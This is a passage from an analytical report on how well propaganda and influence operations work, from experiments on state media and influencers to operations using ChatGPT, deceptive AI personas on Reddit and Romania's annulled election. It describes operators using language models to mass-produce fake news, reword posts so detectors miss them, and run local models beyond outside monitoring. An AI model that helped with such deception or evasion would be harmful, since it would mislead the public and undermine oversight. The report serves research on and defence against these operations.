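*Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) compared propaganda that came openly from Chinese state media with similar messages from pro-China influencers who appeared independent. About 8,600 Americans used a copy of the TikTok app for four minutes. Their feeds contained real videos from state media, real videos from the influencers, or unrelated entertainment. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video in full, and the rest could skip as they would on TikTok.

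The researchers expected both kinds of propaganda to make people like China more. They measured favourability on a four-point scale:

| Effect on favourability towards China | Had to watch | Could skip |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-China influencers | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Chinese state media | −0.09 | −0.09 |

An increase of 0.21 is equivalent to about one viewer in five moving up a single step. Influencers also improved opinions of China's economy, culture and political system. The decline caused by state media was statistically significant only among people who could skip, a group almost four times as large as the group who could not. Both groups reported more anger than people who had watched neither influencers nor state media.

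This doesn't prove that viewers were reacting to the speaker. The influencers mostly showed modern cities, electric cars and fast trains, while the state media videos that did the most harm criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power, including one of Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. An influencer who read out the foreign ministry's complaints about tariffs might have annoyed Americans just as much. Incerti and colleagues describe messenger and message as "bundled treatments" that their experiment couldn't separate.

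The influencers were also real people. Most probably needed no instructions from Beijing, since the researchers estimate that the typical account eligible for TikTok's payments earned $400 to $800 a month from its videos. Participants had agreed beforehand that they might see material from the Chinese government, which may have made them warier than ordinary users, particularly of the official channels.

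An earlier experiment found the opposite effect for state media. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (2025), Daniel Mattingly and colleagues showed people in 19 countries official Chinese and American messages. Chinese videos raised the share who preferred China's political model to America's from 16% to 54%, according to The Diplomat (2024). The Chinese videos came from CGTN, as did some of the state media videos in the TikTok experiment.

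The two studies differ in audience, selection of videos and date, any of which could explain the reversal. Americans watching Chinese officials criticise American tariffs in 2025 were a difficult audience. People elsewhere who saw a case for China's economic record had less reason to take offence. So a government doesn't always make its messages less persuasive by openly putting its name to them, and a disguise probably helps most where the audience already dislikes the sponsor.

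### From one reader to a population

An article can raise agreement by 23 points among its readers, yet the survey by Eady and colleagues found no detectable change in opinion among people with Russian tweets in their feeds. To help explain this gap, the table follows one imaginary article through its audience. The persuasion rate comes from a 2024 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

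| Stage | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The article appears in their feeds | | 2,000,000 |
| They read it | 5% | 100,000 |
| They did not already agree | 30% | 30,000 |
| It persuades them | 30% | 9,000 |
| They still agree on election day | 50% | 4,500 |

At the persuasion rate found in the experiment, agreement among the two million people who could have read the article rises by about 0.2 percentage points. A poll of 1,500 of them would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so it could not reliably detect the rise.

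The 23-point effect in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment is about half a standard deviation on the measure they used. Eady and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations on nearly every outcome they tested. If everyone with Russian tweets in their feeds had read them and reacted as strongly as the people in the experiment, Eady and colleagues should have detected the effect in their survey. The comparison is loose, because opinions on immigration or tariffs are harder to change than belief in an unfamiliar claim.

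**Few people read the propaganda.** Even payment does not guarantee readers. In a field experiment before Taiwan's January 2020 election, Kao (2026, *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters*) invited people to a website carrying political news from *The China Times*, a real newspaper group whose owner has large business interests in China. Participants got daily reminders and were promised about $5 if they averaged three minutes a day on the site for two weeks. Half never visited, and about 22% met the target. Ordinary propaganda has to attract readers without reminders or payment. Incerti and colleagues note that even successful pro-China influencers appear in TikTok users' feeds relatively rarely.

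Many people who read propaganda already agree with it. On Twitter, strong Republicans received far more of the Internet Research Agency's posts than other people did. A forced-reading experiment removes this pattern because it gives the article to people who would never have chosen to read it. That can matter a great deal. Incerti and colleagues cite research by Egami and others in which the people CGTN persuaded most were the least likely to choose to watch it.

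In Kao's experiment, 15.9% of participants who hadn't intended to vote for Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing favoured, shifted towards him after sustained reading of the propaganda. Most of the effect came from nonpartisan voters and from people already friendly to China who were unsure about Han, an unconventional candidate. People sceptical of China showed some signs of moving the other way. Taiwan had unusually many persuadable voters, as about 40% of the electorate belonged to no party. Han still lost the election by 18.5 points.

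**Propaganda competes with other messages.** In the 19-country experiment, American government videos raised preference for the American model by eight points, according to CSIS's *Chinese state media abroad more effective than expected*. Someone who saw both governments' videos would presumably move less than someone who saw only China's. On Twitter in 2016, posts from national news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. Much larger changes to people's feeds have had little measurable effect on opinion. One of the studies done with Meta around the 2020 election, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, found that reshared posts spread political news without detectably affecting beliefs.

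However, Kao's participants could read whatever else they liked throughout the two weeks, and *The China Times* still influenced some of them. Opposing messages probably reduce the effect of propaganda without eliminating it.

**Effects fade.** This explanation has the least evidence, because few of these researchers questioned people again later. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, showed Chinese participants videos modelled on state television news and found an effect on their policy views up to 48 hours later. That is long enough to show that people weren't only repeating what they had just heard, but an election may be months away. After four weeks, a 23-point effect would be under 1.5 points if it halved every week, but most of it would remain if it halved every three months. Kao surveyed voters the day after the election, and Incerti and colleagues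 surveyed participants straight after the videos, so neither study shows which rate is closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of propaganda do not fade quickly. A systematic review, *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, describes experiments by Emily Thorson in which a false story still affected people's attitudes after they had accepted that it was false. This effect, which Thorson calls a "belief echo", means that exposing a persona may not undo everything it achieved.

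### What forced reading cannot show

These experiments measured people's opinions, which don't always lead to action. Incerti and colleagues gave participants a chance to sign a petition that commemorated the Tiananmen massacre and condemned the Chinese government. Neither the influencers nor state media detectably changed how many signed, even though the influencers had made people like China more.

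A single session also can't reproduce the effect of following a persona for a year. Readers who trusted an account such as Blacktivist might have responded to it more strongly than strangers would, or they might have stopped noticing it. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their experiment may understate what propagandists could achieve by repeating a claim in many articles, but they tested only one article per subject.

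None of the experiments isolated the effect of the invented author either. To do that, researchers would have to give the same article to three groups, with a made-up journalist's name and photograph for one, an honest government byline for another and no byline for the third. RAND's disclosure test comes closest, but it measures how people respond when they learn that a meme is Russian, not how their confidence in it would have changed if a convincing fictional American had posted it.

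Finally, averages give every reader equal weight, so an experiment on thousands of ordinary adults can't estimate the chance that a claim will reach one powerful person who acts on it, as Kwame Nkrumah did.

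## Operations that have used generative AI since 2023

Since 2023, operators have used language models to write articles, posts, pitches to editors and reports to their own bosses. Investigators have judged the results much as they judged older operations, by counting articles, views, followers and press pickups, so the two periods can be compared. Almost nobody has measured how a recent operation affected what people believe.

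### DCWeekly before and after

The closest thing to a before-and-after test comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as a Washington news outlet and listed invented journalists as its staff. It belonged to a Russian network, now usually called Storm-1516, that invents stories about Ukrainian corruption and passes them off as news. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (2025) analyses 22,889 of those articles from April to November 2023, about 94 a day.

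Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and swapped in DCWeekly's name. After that date the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories on other sites. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained leftover notes about the operators' instructions, which included favouring Republicans and being cynical about NATO. The operators also had the model score news stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

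The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline. The average score for how widely each article's content was spread across 28 topics also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers call this almost a doubling, but it is an increase of about 55%. Articles about guns and crime became more common, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

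The study covers only one site and one switch to AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed that September. A bigger budget or a new manager could also have raised output, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other internal changes.

To test persuasion, they randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed data from 880 of those adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. If about 440 people read articles from each period, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a small gain or loss from AI.

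Professional partisan writers at RT and the Gateway Pundit wrote the older articles. GPT-3 rewrote similar material into original-looking text for DCWeekly with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, but there is no sign that it made the text more persuasive.

Wack and colleagues had the site's publishing record but no visitor numbers, so nobody knows whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers. The site's best-known success was the operators' carefully crafted false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten news around it served mainly to make the site look like a busy newspaper to anyone who followed a link.

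AI may have helped more after the site was exposed. Within months, several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities. PeaceData's operators relied on paid freelancers, so they could not have replaced their site as cheaply.

### What the AI companies have caught

OpenAI has published the longest series of reports on operations that used AI. It had exposed 30 such operations in about two and a half years by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The company grades many of them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo invented before joining its staff.

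None of the first five operations, which OpenAI exposed in May 2024, scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Some later operations scored higher. The table draws on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and on press coverage of the October 2026 cases.

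| Operation | Exposed | What the operators mainly used ChatGPT for | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | May 2024 | Social media posts and comments | None above Two |
| Trolling Stone, which defended a Russian accused of running a cult in Argentina | February 2026 | Articles in Spanish, and comments on them | Low Four |
| No Bell, a Russian operation in Africa | February 2026 | Articles under an invented academic's name | Low Four |
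| Fish Food, linked to the Russian network Rybar | February 2026 | Posts and batches of comments | High Three |
| International Burke Institute, a think tank promoted from Russia | August 2026 | Posts advertising its website | Low Three |
| Dark Clark, a Russian operation in Latin America | October 2026 | Reports to superiors | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation | October 2026 | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Four for the articles, Two for its comments |

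At least four of the 30 operations, or 13%, therefore reached the mainstream press or went further. Britain's Information Research Department recorded a press reaction to 10% of its forgeries and invented groups. The two figures are too different to show an improvement, since the British count included hostile coverage and the operations rated a low Four earned that rating for articles on regional news sites. Still, a much better technology might have been expected to produce a figure well above 13%.

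The rise from Two to Five is also weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI may have become more inclined to publish its most striking cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the cases in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are the most notable it found and not typical. More of the skilled operators may also be using ChatGPT now simply because most office workers do. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that few of the operations OpenAI tracks rise above a One or a Two.

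Much of the AI work was clerical. According to WGBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the Chinese operators of one network, Sneer Review, used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to them, so that the posts seemed to have attracted discussion, and then to draft a performance review of their own work. The Burke Institute's operators filled its website without ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including one by three migration researchers that the site credited to a professor of food science.

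The Fish Food case happens to show how the same kind of text performed on accounts of different sizes. A Russian operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of each account's following probably mattered more than AI authorship. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and six tweets are a tiny sample, but platform records from before 2023 also support it.

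AI-made material can find an audience. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that automated almost every stage of production, including scripts, narration and pictures. One channel had 13 subscribers, while another had more than a million. Several channels were years older than the network's activity, so the operators may have bought or reused accounts that already had viewers.

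Each company's figures leave out activity on other companies' models. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The reports also mentioned Chinese models that operators ran on their own machines, where no outside company could monitor them.

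Escaping supervision did not improve that campaign's results. OpenAI found YouTube videos from it with at most four views, and tweets that mostly had no engagement. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts within days. The wider Chinese effort still employed at least hundreds of people, so AI had not replaced the workforce.

Google and Meta have reported much the same, though their evidence is older. In May 2024, a few months after Google's report on Spamouflage, Meta said that AI had not hampered its ability to disrupt covert networks, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

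### Fake authors, then and now

Bogus Bylines used the same method as the older fake journalists, so it can be compared with them directly. From July 2025 to October 2026, Iranian operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under seven invented names. They used ChatGPT to improve the English and write the emails to editors.

| Invented authors | Active | Number of names | Articles found | Where |
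|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice Donovan (GRU) | 2016–17 | 1 | 28 | More than a dozen sites |
| Pro-Emirati writers (sponsor unknown) | 2019–20 | 19 | More than 90 | 46 publications |
| Manuel Godsin (Russian, AI-assisted) | Exposed 2026 | 1 | 53 | African news sites |
| Bogus Bylines (Iranian, AI-assisted) | 2025–26 | 7 | Almost 100 | About a dozen |

The Iranian personas placed about six or seven articles a month, and the pro-Emirati ones seven or eight. Each Iranian persona placed about 14 articles, compared with five for each pro-Emirati one, but the older pro-Emirati group got into four times as many publications. Its outlets were also better known than the Iranians' outlets, which OpenAI described as small to medium. However, one of the Iranians' outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops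 that used ChatGPT*.

Some of those hundred articles were also published without an editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without staff review. Others needed approval. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

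Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text that real outlets would accept, and that such an operation would have struggled much more a few years earlier. CounterPunch's rejections of Sophie Mangal support his view, but Donovan's operators had avoided the language problem by plagiarising, and the people behind the pro-Emirati names got their articles accepted without a chatbot. AI seems to have brought a weaker team up to a standard that better teams had already reached.

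Investigators still have no record of rejected pitches. ChatGPT's logs could in principle show how many pitches the Iranians drafted, which would let investigators calculate the acceptance rate that is missing for every earlier case. Nothing published so far includes the number of drafts.

Manuel Godsin, the invented academic in the No Bell operation, supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. His photograph also appeared on a law student's profile on a Russian website. The largest Facebook page supporting him had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. African newspapers, including South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, still published his articles. Apparently nobody there searched the Norwegian research database, which has no record of him.

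Dark Clark, the only operation that OpenAI has placed in Category Five, depended even less on machine-written text. Its operators used an invented woman named Mia Clark to run a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Local researchers they hired, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote most of what the centre published. PeaceData's operators had used freelancers in the same way in 2020.

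The operation was rated Five because of a forged email. The operators say that in May 2026 they wrote to schools in Lima in the name of the regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported that one school held such an event, a Polish site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's admirers from Poland.

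Every step of this operation resembled the work of British forgers in the 1960s. OpenAI said that in most cases it had not seen the operators use its models to create campaign material, although they did use ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and scripts of fake recordings. One recording, in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to warn that La Paz would lose its water supply, drew an official denial. The operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, as other operators have done. NPR reports that OpenAI compared the campaigns and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts by fake accounts did.

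### Overload and Storm-1516

Two Russian operations with large supplies of AI material had different results. The first sends its fakes to media organisations and fact-checkers, whose job is to expose them. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted more than 700 emails to them from September 2024, along with nearly 600 pieces of falsified content that used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. A newsroom that publishes a correction spends time on the fake and also tells its own readers about it.

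Overload's output almost quadrupled, from about 19 pieces a month to 73. The operation produced about 230 pieces in the year to June 2024. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports 587 in a later eight-month period, most of them made with free online AI tools. But several of those pieces often pushed the same story, so the number of new claims grew more slowly than the number of pieces.

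ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, left Telegram out of its analysis because Overload's posts there often seem to be intended for Russian speakers rather than Western readers. At least one Overload item has spread widely. In February 2025 Elon Musk shared a video that researchers have linked to the operation. It was made to look like a report by the entertainment channel E! News and claimed that the US aid agency had paid film stars to visit Ukraine. One famous sharer among nearly 600 items is a similar result to that of Secondary Infektion, whose 2,500 items led to one press conference.

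Storm-1516 makes far fewer claims but gets far more attention for each. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, counted 24 false claims about the war from Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 from RT and Sputnik together. In November 2025, five Storm-1516 claims appeared in 11,900 articles and posts and got 43 million views, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025). That averages 8.6 million views per claim and about 3,600 per article or post. A single post about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, got at least 2.3 million views, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*.

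These totals are much larger than those recorded for comparable older operations, such as Secondary Infektion's few hundred views per article. Part of the gap exists because X began showing view counts to everyone only in late 2022, so investigators of earlier Twitter networks usually had to rely on likes and retweets, which are much lower than view counts. The operators' own accounts can also add to the views. Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026), in *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, report that 30 false claims about France and Germany reached "hundreds of millions of viewers". The two countries together have about 150 million inhabitants, so the figure must either count views rather than people or include many people who live elsewhere.

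Even with these corrections, Storm-1516 is the best candidate for an operation that outperforms its predecessors. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that JD Vance repeated one of the operation's stories, which is a Category Five result.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. In late 2023 the network posted YouTube videos in which real people posed as whistleblowers, and it later replaced them with AI-generated personas and deepfakes. The yacht story reached Congress before that change, so the network evidently could spread its stories with hired actors. AI made the actors unnecessary, which saves money and removes people who might expose the operation.

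The network's distribution may matter more, but it doesn't guarantee readers either. REST Media, a supposedly independent analysis site based in Serbia, was promoted for a long time through the same channels that carry Storm-1516's stories. It closed in March 2026 and blamed outside pressure. According to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, most of its articles had fewer than 1,000 views and only a few had more than 2,000. Scandals about presidents spread through those channels much better than geopolitical analysis does, and people invented such scandals long before language models existed.

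### GoLaxy's plans

The companies' reports cover operators who were caught using a chatbot built by someone else. GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that works closely in line with the government's interests, seems to have built its own system. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* summarises leaked internal documents from the company, which researchers at Vanderbilt University described in 2025. GoLaxy's software collects information from people's social media profiles and creates synthetic personas that adapt what they say to each audience. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

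According to the documents, GoLaxy used such personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's national security law. The documents also describe tools built on DeepSeek's reasoning model, which DeepSeek released a year after the election, so GoLaxy must have used an earlier and presumably weaker system in Taiwan.

GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not independently verify the documents. If they are genuine, they are good evidence of what a contractor wants to sell, but they contain no known measure of results. Like the firms behind Doppelganger, GoLaxy had a reason to exaggerate. A profile of a member of Congress does not show that anyone tried to influence that person, and Axios reports no case in which one of the personas approached an American politician.

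### Personas that reply

GoLaxy's plan matters because its personas are meant to reply to people. Earlier fake accounts mostly just posted, since each real conversation took a staff member's time. That helps explain why the Internet Research Agency's list of American contacts was so short.

AI can also improve the older method of having many accounts repeat one message. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model reword posts that real campaigns had copied and pasted about the 2020 US election and Covid-19. They then showed 1,200 people either the identical posts, the reworded ones or unrelated material.

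Repeating the claims in identical or reworded posts did not significantly raise belief in them across the whole sample. The reworded posts raised people's estimates of how much of the public agreed with the false story by about 1.7 points. The identical posts raised them by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two effects was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that rewording works better. Republicans, who believed the claims more to begin with, did respond more strongly to the reworded posts.

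The clearest benefit of generative AI was in avoiding notice. People were less willing to share identical posts, but not reworded ones, which AI-text detectors also failed to spot. Spamouflage's operators, who posted identical comments, would have gained something from rewording them, but they would still have needed readers.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their undisclosed accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by a language model, and some posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used software to guess the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from earlier posts, then tailored the reply to those traits.

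Users of this forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their mind. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the AI comments earned deltas between three and six times as often as the human average. Tailored replies did barely better than untailored ones. The researchers wrote that no user had said they suspected the accounts were AI. When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment in April 2025, the moderators filed a complaint, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

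The experiment is the closest thing to a field test of fabricated AI personas, but the setting was unusually favourable. Everyone who posted had asked to hear the other side, and a poster could award a delta for a good point without lastingly changing their view. The researchers compared their accounts with whoever else commented, including people who had written one careless line. They had no group of AI accounts that argued equally well but were openly labelled as AI, so the deltas can't show how much the invented life stories added.

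Larger experiments have measured how persuasive chatbots are when they don't use a fake persona. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The version that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television-style advertisements in the two previous elections. In similar tests in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

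Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran an even bigger experiment, which *Science* published the same month. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation was about 40–50% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That partly fills a gap, because few of the experiments with propaganda articles questioned people again later. The most persuasive versions of the models made the most factual claims, and they also got more of them wrong.

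Unlike an article, which makes the same case to everyone, a persona that replies can find out which part of the case a person rejects and respond with a relevant fact or example, then do the same with the next objection. It can also move to private messages, where other users and investigators can't see what it says. Trained human canvassers can do this too, so the number of canvassers used to limit how many people could be reached this way.

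The limit now is more likely to be the number of people willing to talk. Participants in both large experiments knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed to take part, mostly for money. Strangers on social media have no such reason to answer. The Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to reply to real users on Substack, a newsletter platform, and usually asked them to follow the institute's channel, but its accounts stayed small. The Iranian operation's batches of comments in English and Persian got few replies.

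Fraudsters have gone further with generative AI than propagandists have. In a scam that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, criminals probably based in Cambodia used paid advertisements to promote a fake dating agency to young Indonesian men. Those who clicked met a flirtatious chatbot that posed as a receptionist and passed them on to human staff, who pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. The victims were looking for company, whereas a propagandist would first have to find people who wanted to talk about politics.

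### Romania's annulled election

The largest institutional consequence attributed to fake accounts in this period was the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

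The decision followed the release of intelligence documents about TikTok, where Georgescu had been extremely popular. They described a network of about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and reported that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. The documents compared the campaign to Russian methods but gave the public little proof that Russia had organised it.

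Later in December the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one set of the campaign's influencer videos to money from the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents. The videos described an ideal president without naming anybody, and many of the comments beneath them named Georgescu. The party said that somebody had hijacked the party's own campaign. If so, the fake accounts had used influencers paid by a rival to reach those influencers' followers.

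The role of AI is even less clear. The court's ruling referred to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign, but the public evidence mostly concerned coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations. Operators could have done all of that without generative AI. AI may well have written some of the comments, but nobody has published a count.

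Nobody has linked survey responses to Romanian TikTok feeds either, so the number of votes the campaign won is unknown. Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes, some 350,000 more than the candidate in third place. If the campaign's recruits would otherwise have stayed at home, it had to supply about one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. That is a very large effect compared with those in the American surveys, though a little-known candidate in a crowded field can gain much more from publicity than Donald Trump could in 2016.

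The rerun in May 2025 suggests that much of Georgescu's support was real. The authorities had barred him from running, and George Simion, a nationalist who had taken up his cause, won 41% in the first round before losing the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Some of Simion's first-round votes may have come from anger at the annulment, so the 41% doesn't measure what Georgescu would have won without the fake accounts.

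The case is a Six on the Breakout Scale because the campaign directly changed events. But the judges cancelled the election because of what they believed the campaign had done and how it had been paid for, and they didn't need to know how many people it had persuaded. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

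## Estimating what AI-generated personas add

The impact that AI-generated personas add to an operation is the number of people it influences with them minus the number it would have influenced without AI. Nobody can run the same operation both ways, so a forecaster's estimate has to start from how often past operations succeeded.

### Success rates in the record

The table sorts the best-documented online operations that began before generative AI by the highest category they reached on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo graded some of them, and the other grades follow from his definitions.

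| Highest category | Operations |
|---|---|
| Two | PeaceData, the pro-American network, the Iran-linked news sites, Doppelganger up to mid-2023 |
| Four | The GRU's fake Syrian news site and its writers, the GRU's leak personas (at least Four) |
| Five | Secondary Infektion, Spamouflage, the pro-Emirati opinion writers |
| Six | The Internet Research Agency, Indian Chronicles |

Seven of these 11 operations reached the press or went further. That is a poor guide to the usual success rate, because investigators write at length about operations that got somewhere. A better estimate needs a count of failures as well as successes, and few such counts exist:

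| Outcome | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders spread the content (Three or higher) | At least 6 of the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed | 20% | 10–37% |
| The press reacted, favourably or not | About 35 of 350 British operations, 1951–75 | 10% | 7–14% |
| The press carried the content uncritically (Four or higher) | At least 4 of OpenAI's 30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| A politician or celebrity amplified it (Five or higher) | 1 of OpenAI's 30 | 3% | 1–17% |
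| It directly affected events (Six) | None of OpenAI's 30 | 0% | 0–11% |
| A single story reached Category Five | 1 of Secondary Infektion's 2,500 items | 0.04% | 0.001–0.2% |

The intervals are wide even though they allow only for chance. They are also not enough to determine whether AI has raised the success rate, because the only comparable earlier count is the British one and Meta has not published a grade for each network it removed. If the true rate of press breakouts had doubled from 10% to 20%, OpenAI would need to expose about 85 operations to detect the change reliably, which would take about seven years at its present pace.

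Because some operations go undetected, the true rates could be higher or lower. Suppose investigators missed 30 operations, as many as they caught. If none of those reached the press, the rate for Category Four or higher falls from 13% to 7%. If ten did without anyone noticing, it rises to 23%. The higher figure is plausible because platforms tend to catch crude accounts first, but press stories also attract investigators, so successful operations are more likely to be counted.

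The scale adds its own distortions. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* puts an operation in Category Six if it includes a call for violence, so a Six doesn't always mean the operation had any effect. The scale also misses personas that quietly befriend a few people.

For a campaign run by people with AI tools, reasonable starting points are about a one in ten chance of uncritical press coverage and a one in thirty chance of a politician's endorsement. Neither figure measures how many people's minds an operation changed.

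### From 32 million people to 11,200 votes

A rough estimate of changed minds multiplies four numbers:

*people reached × share who take it in × change per person × share of the change that lasts*

The Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016 is the best case for this estimate because Eady and colleagues supply most of the inputs. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen the agency's tweets. About 10% of users received nearly all of them, so the real audience was probably about 3.2 million people. If half of those people noticed the tweets, that leaves 1.6 million.

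Eady and colleagues cite studies of Facebook advertisements and campaign videos that found shifts in vote choice of about 0.7 percentage points. They suggest treating this as an upper bound on the change per person from the Russian tweets. The figure is already a change in votes, so the fourth factor is 1. The result is 1.6 million × 0.7%, or 11,200 votes across the country.

An experiment on chatbots leads to the same estimate of 0.7 points. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed some Americans a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, and had others discuss the subject with a chatbot. Both treatments raised support by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign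 professionals how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, which would reduce the 5-point effect to 0.7 points.

The agreement is partly luck, since the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the 11,200.

| Changed assumption | Votes |
|---|---|
| None | 11,200 |
| The heavy recipients are 10% of all 51 million Twitter users, not of the 32 million | 17,900 |
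| All 32 million count as the audience | 112,000 |
| Only 5% notice the tweets | 1,100 |
| Everyone in the audience notices them | 22,400 |
| The shift is 0.05 points (the most pessimistic expert) | 800 |
| The shift is 3 points (the most optimistic expert) | 48,000 |

The second row is probably more accurate than the first, because Eady and colleagues calculated the 10% from their whole sample. Combining the lowest values gives 80 votes and combining the highest gives 960,000, but the survey evidence makes the higher figure unlikely. The upper end of Eady and colleagues' interval, 0.78 points, comes to about 400,000 votes even if every Twitter user voted.

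If the 11,200 votes were distributed across states in proportion to the electorate, about 1,100 of them would have been in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where about 39,000 people would have had to switch to change the result. The 1,100 figure may be too high, since many of the heaviest recipients were strong Republicans who already planned to vote for Trump. A shift of 11,200 votes averages about 0.02 percentage points across all Twitter users. The survey's margin of error was nearly one point, so it could not detect or rule out an effect that small.

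The fourth factor matters more for persuasion that happens long before a vote, and its size depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a little under 40% of the rise in support for in-state tuition remained after five weeks, compared with about 57% of the chatbot's effect on an average of three related questions.

### What cheaper text is worth

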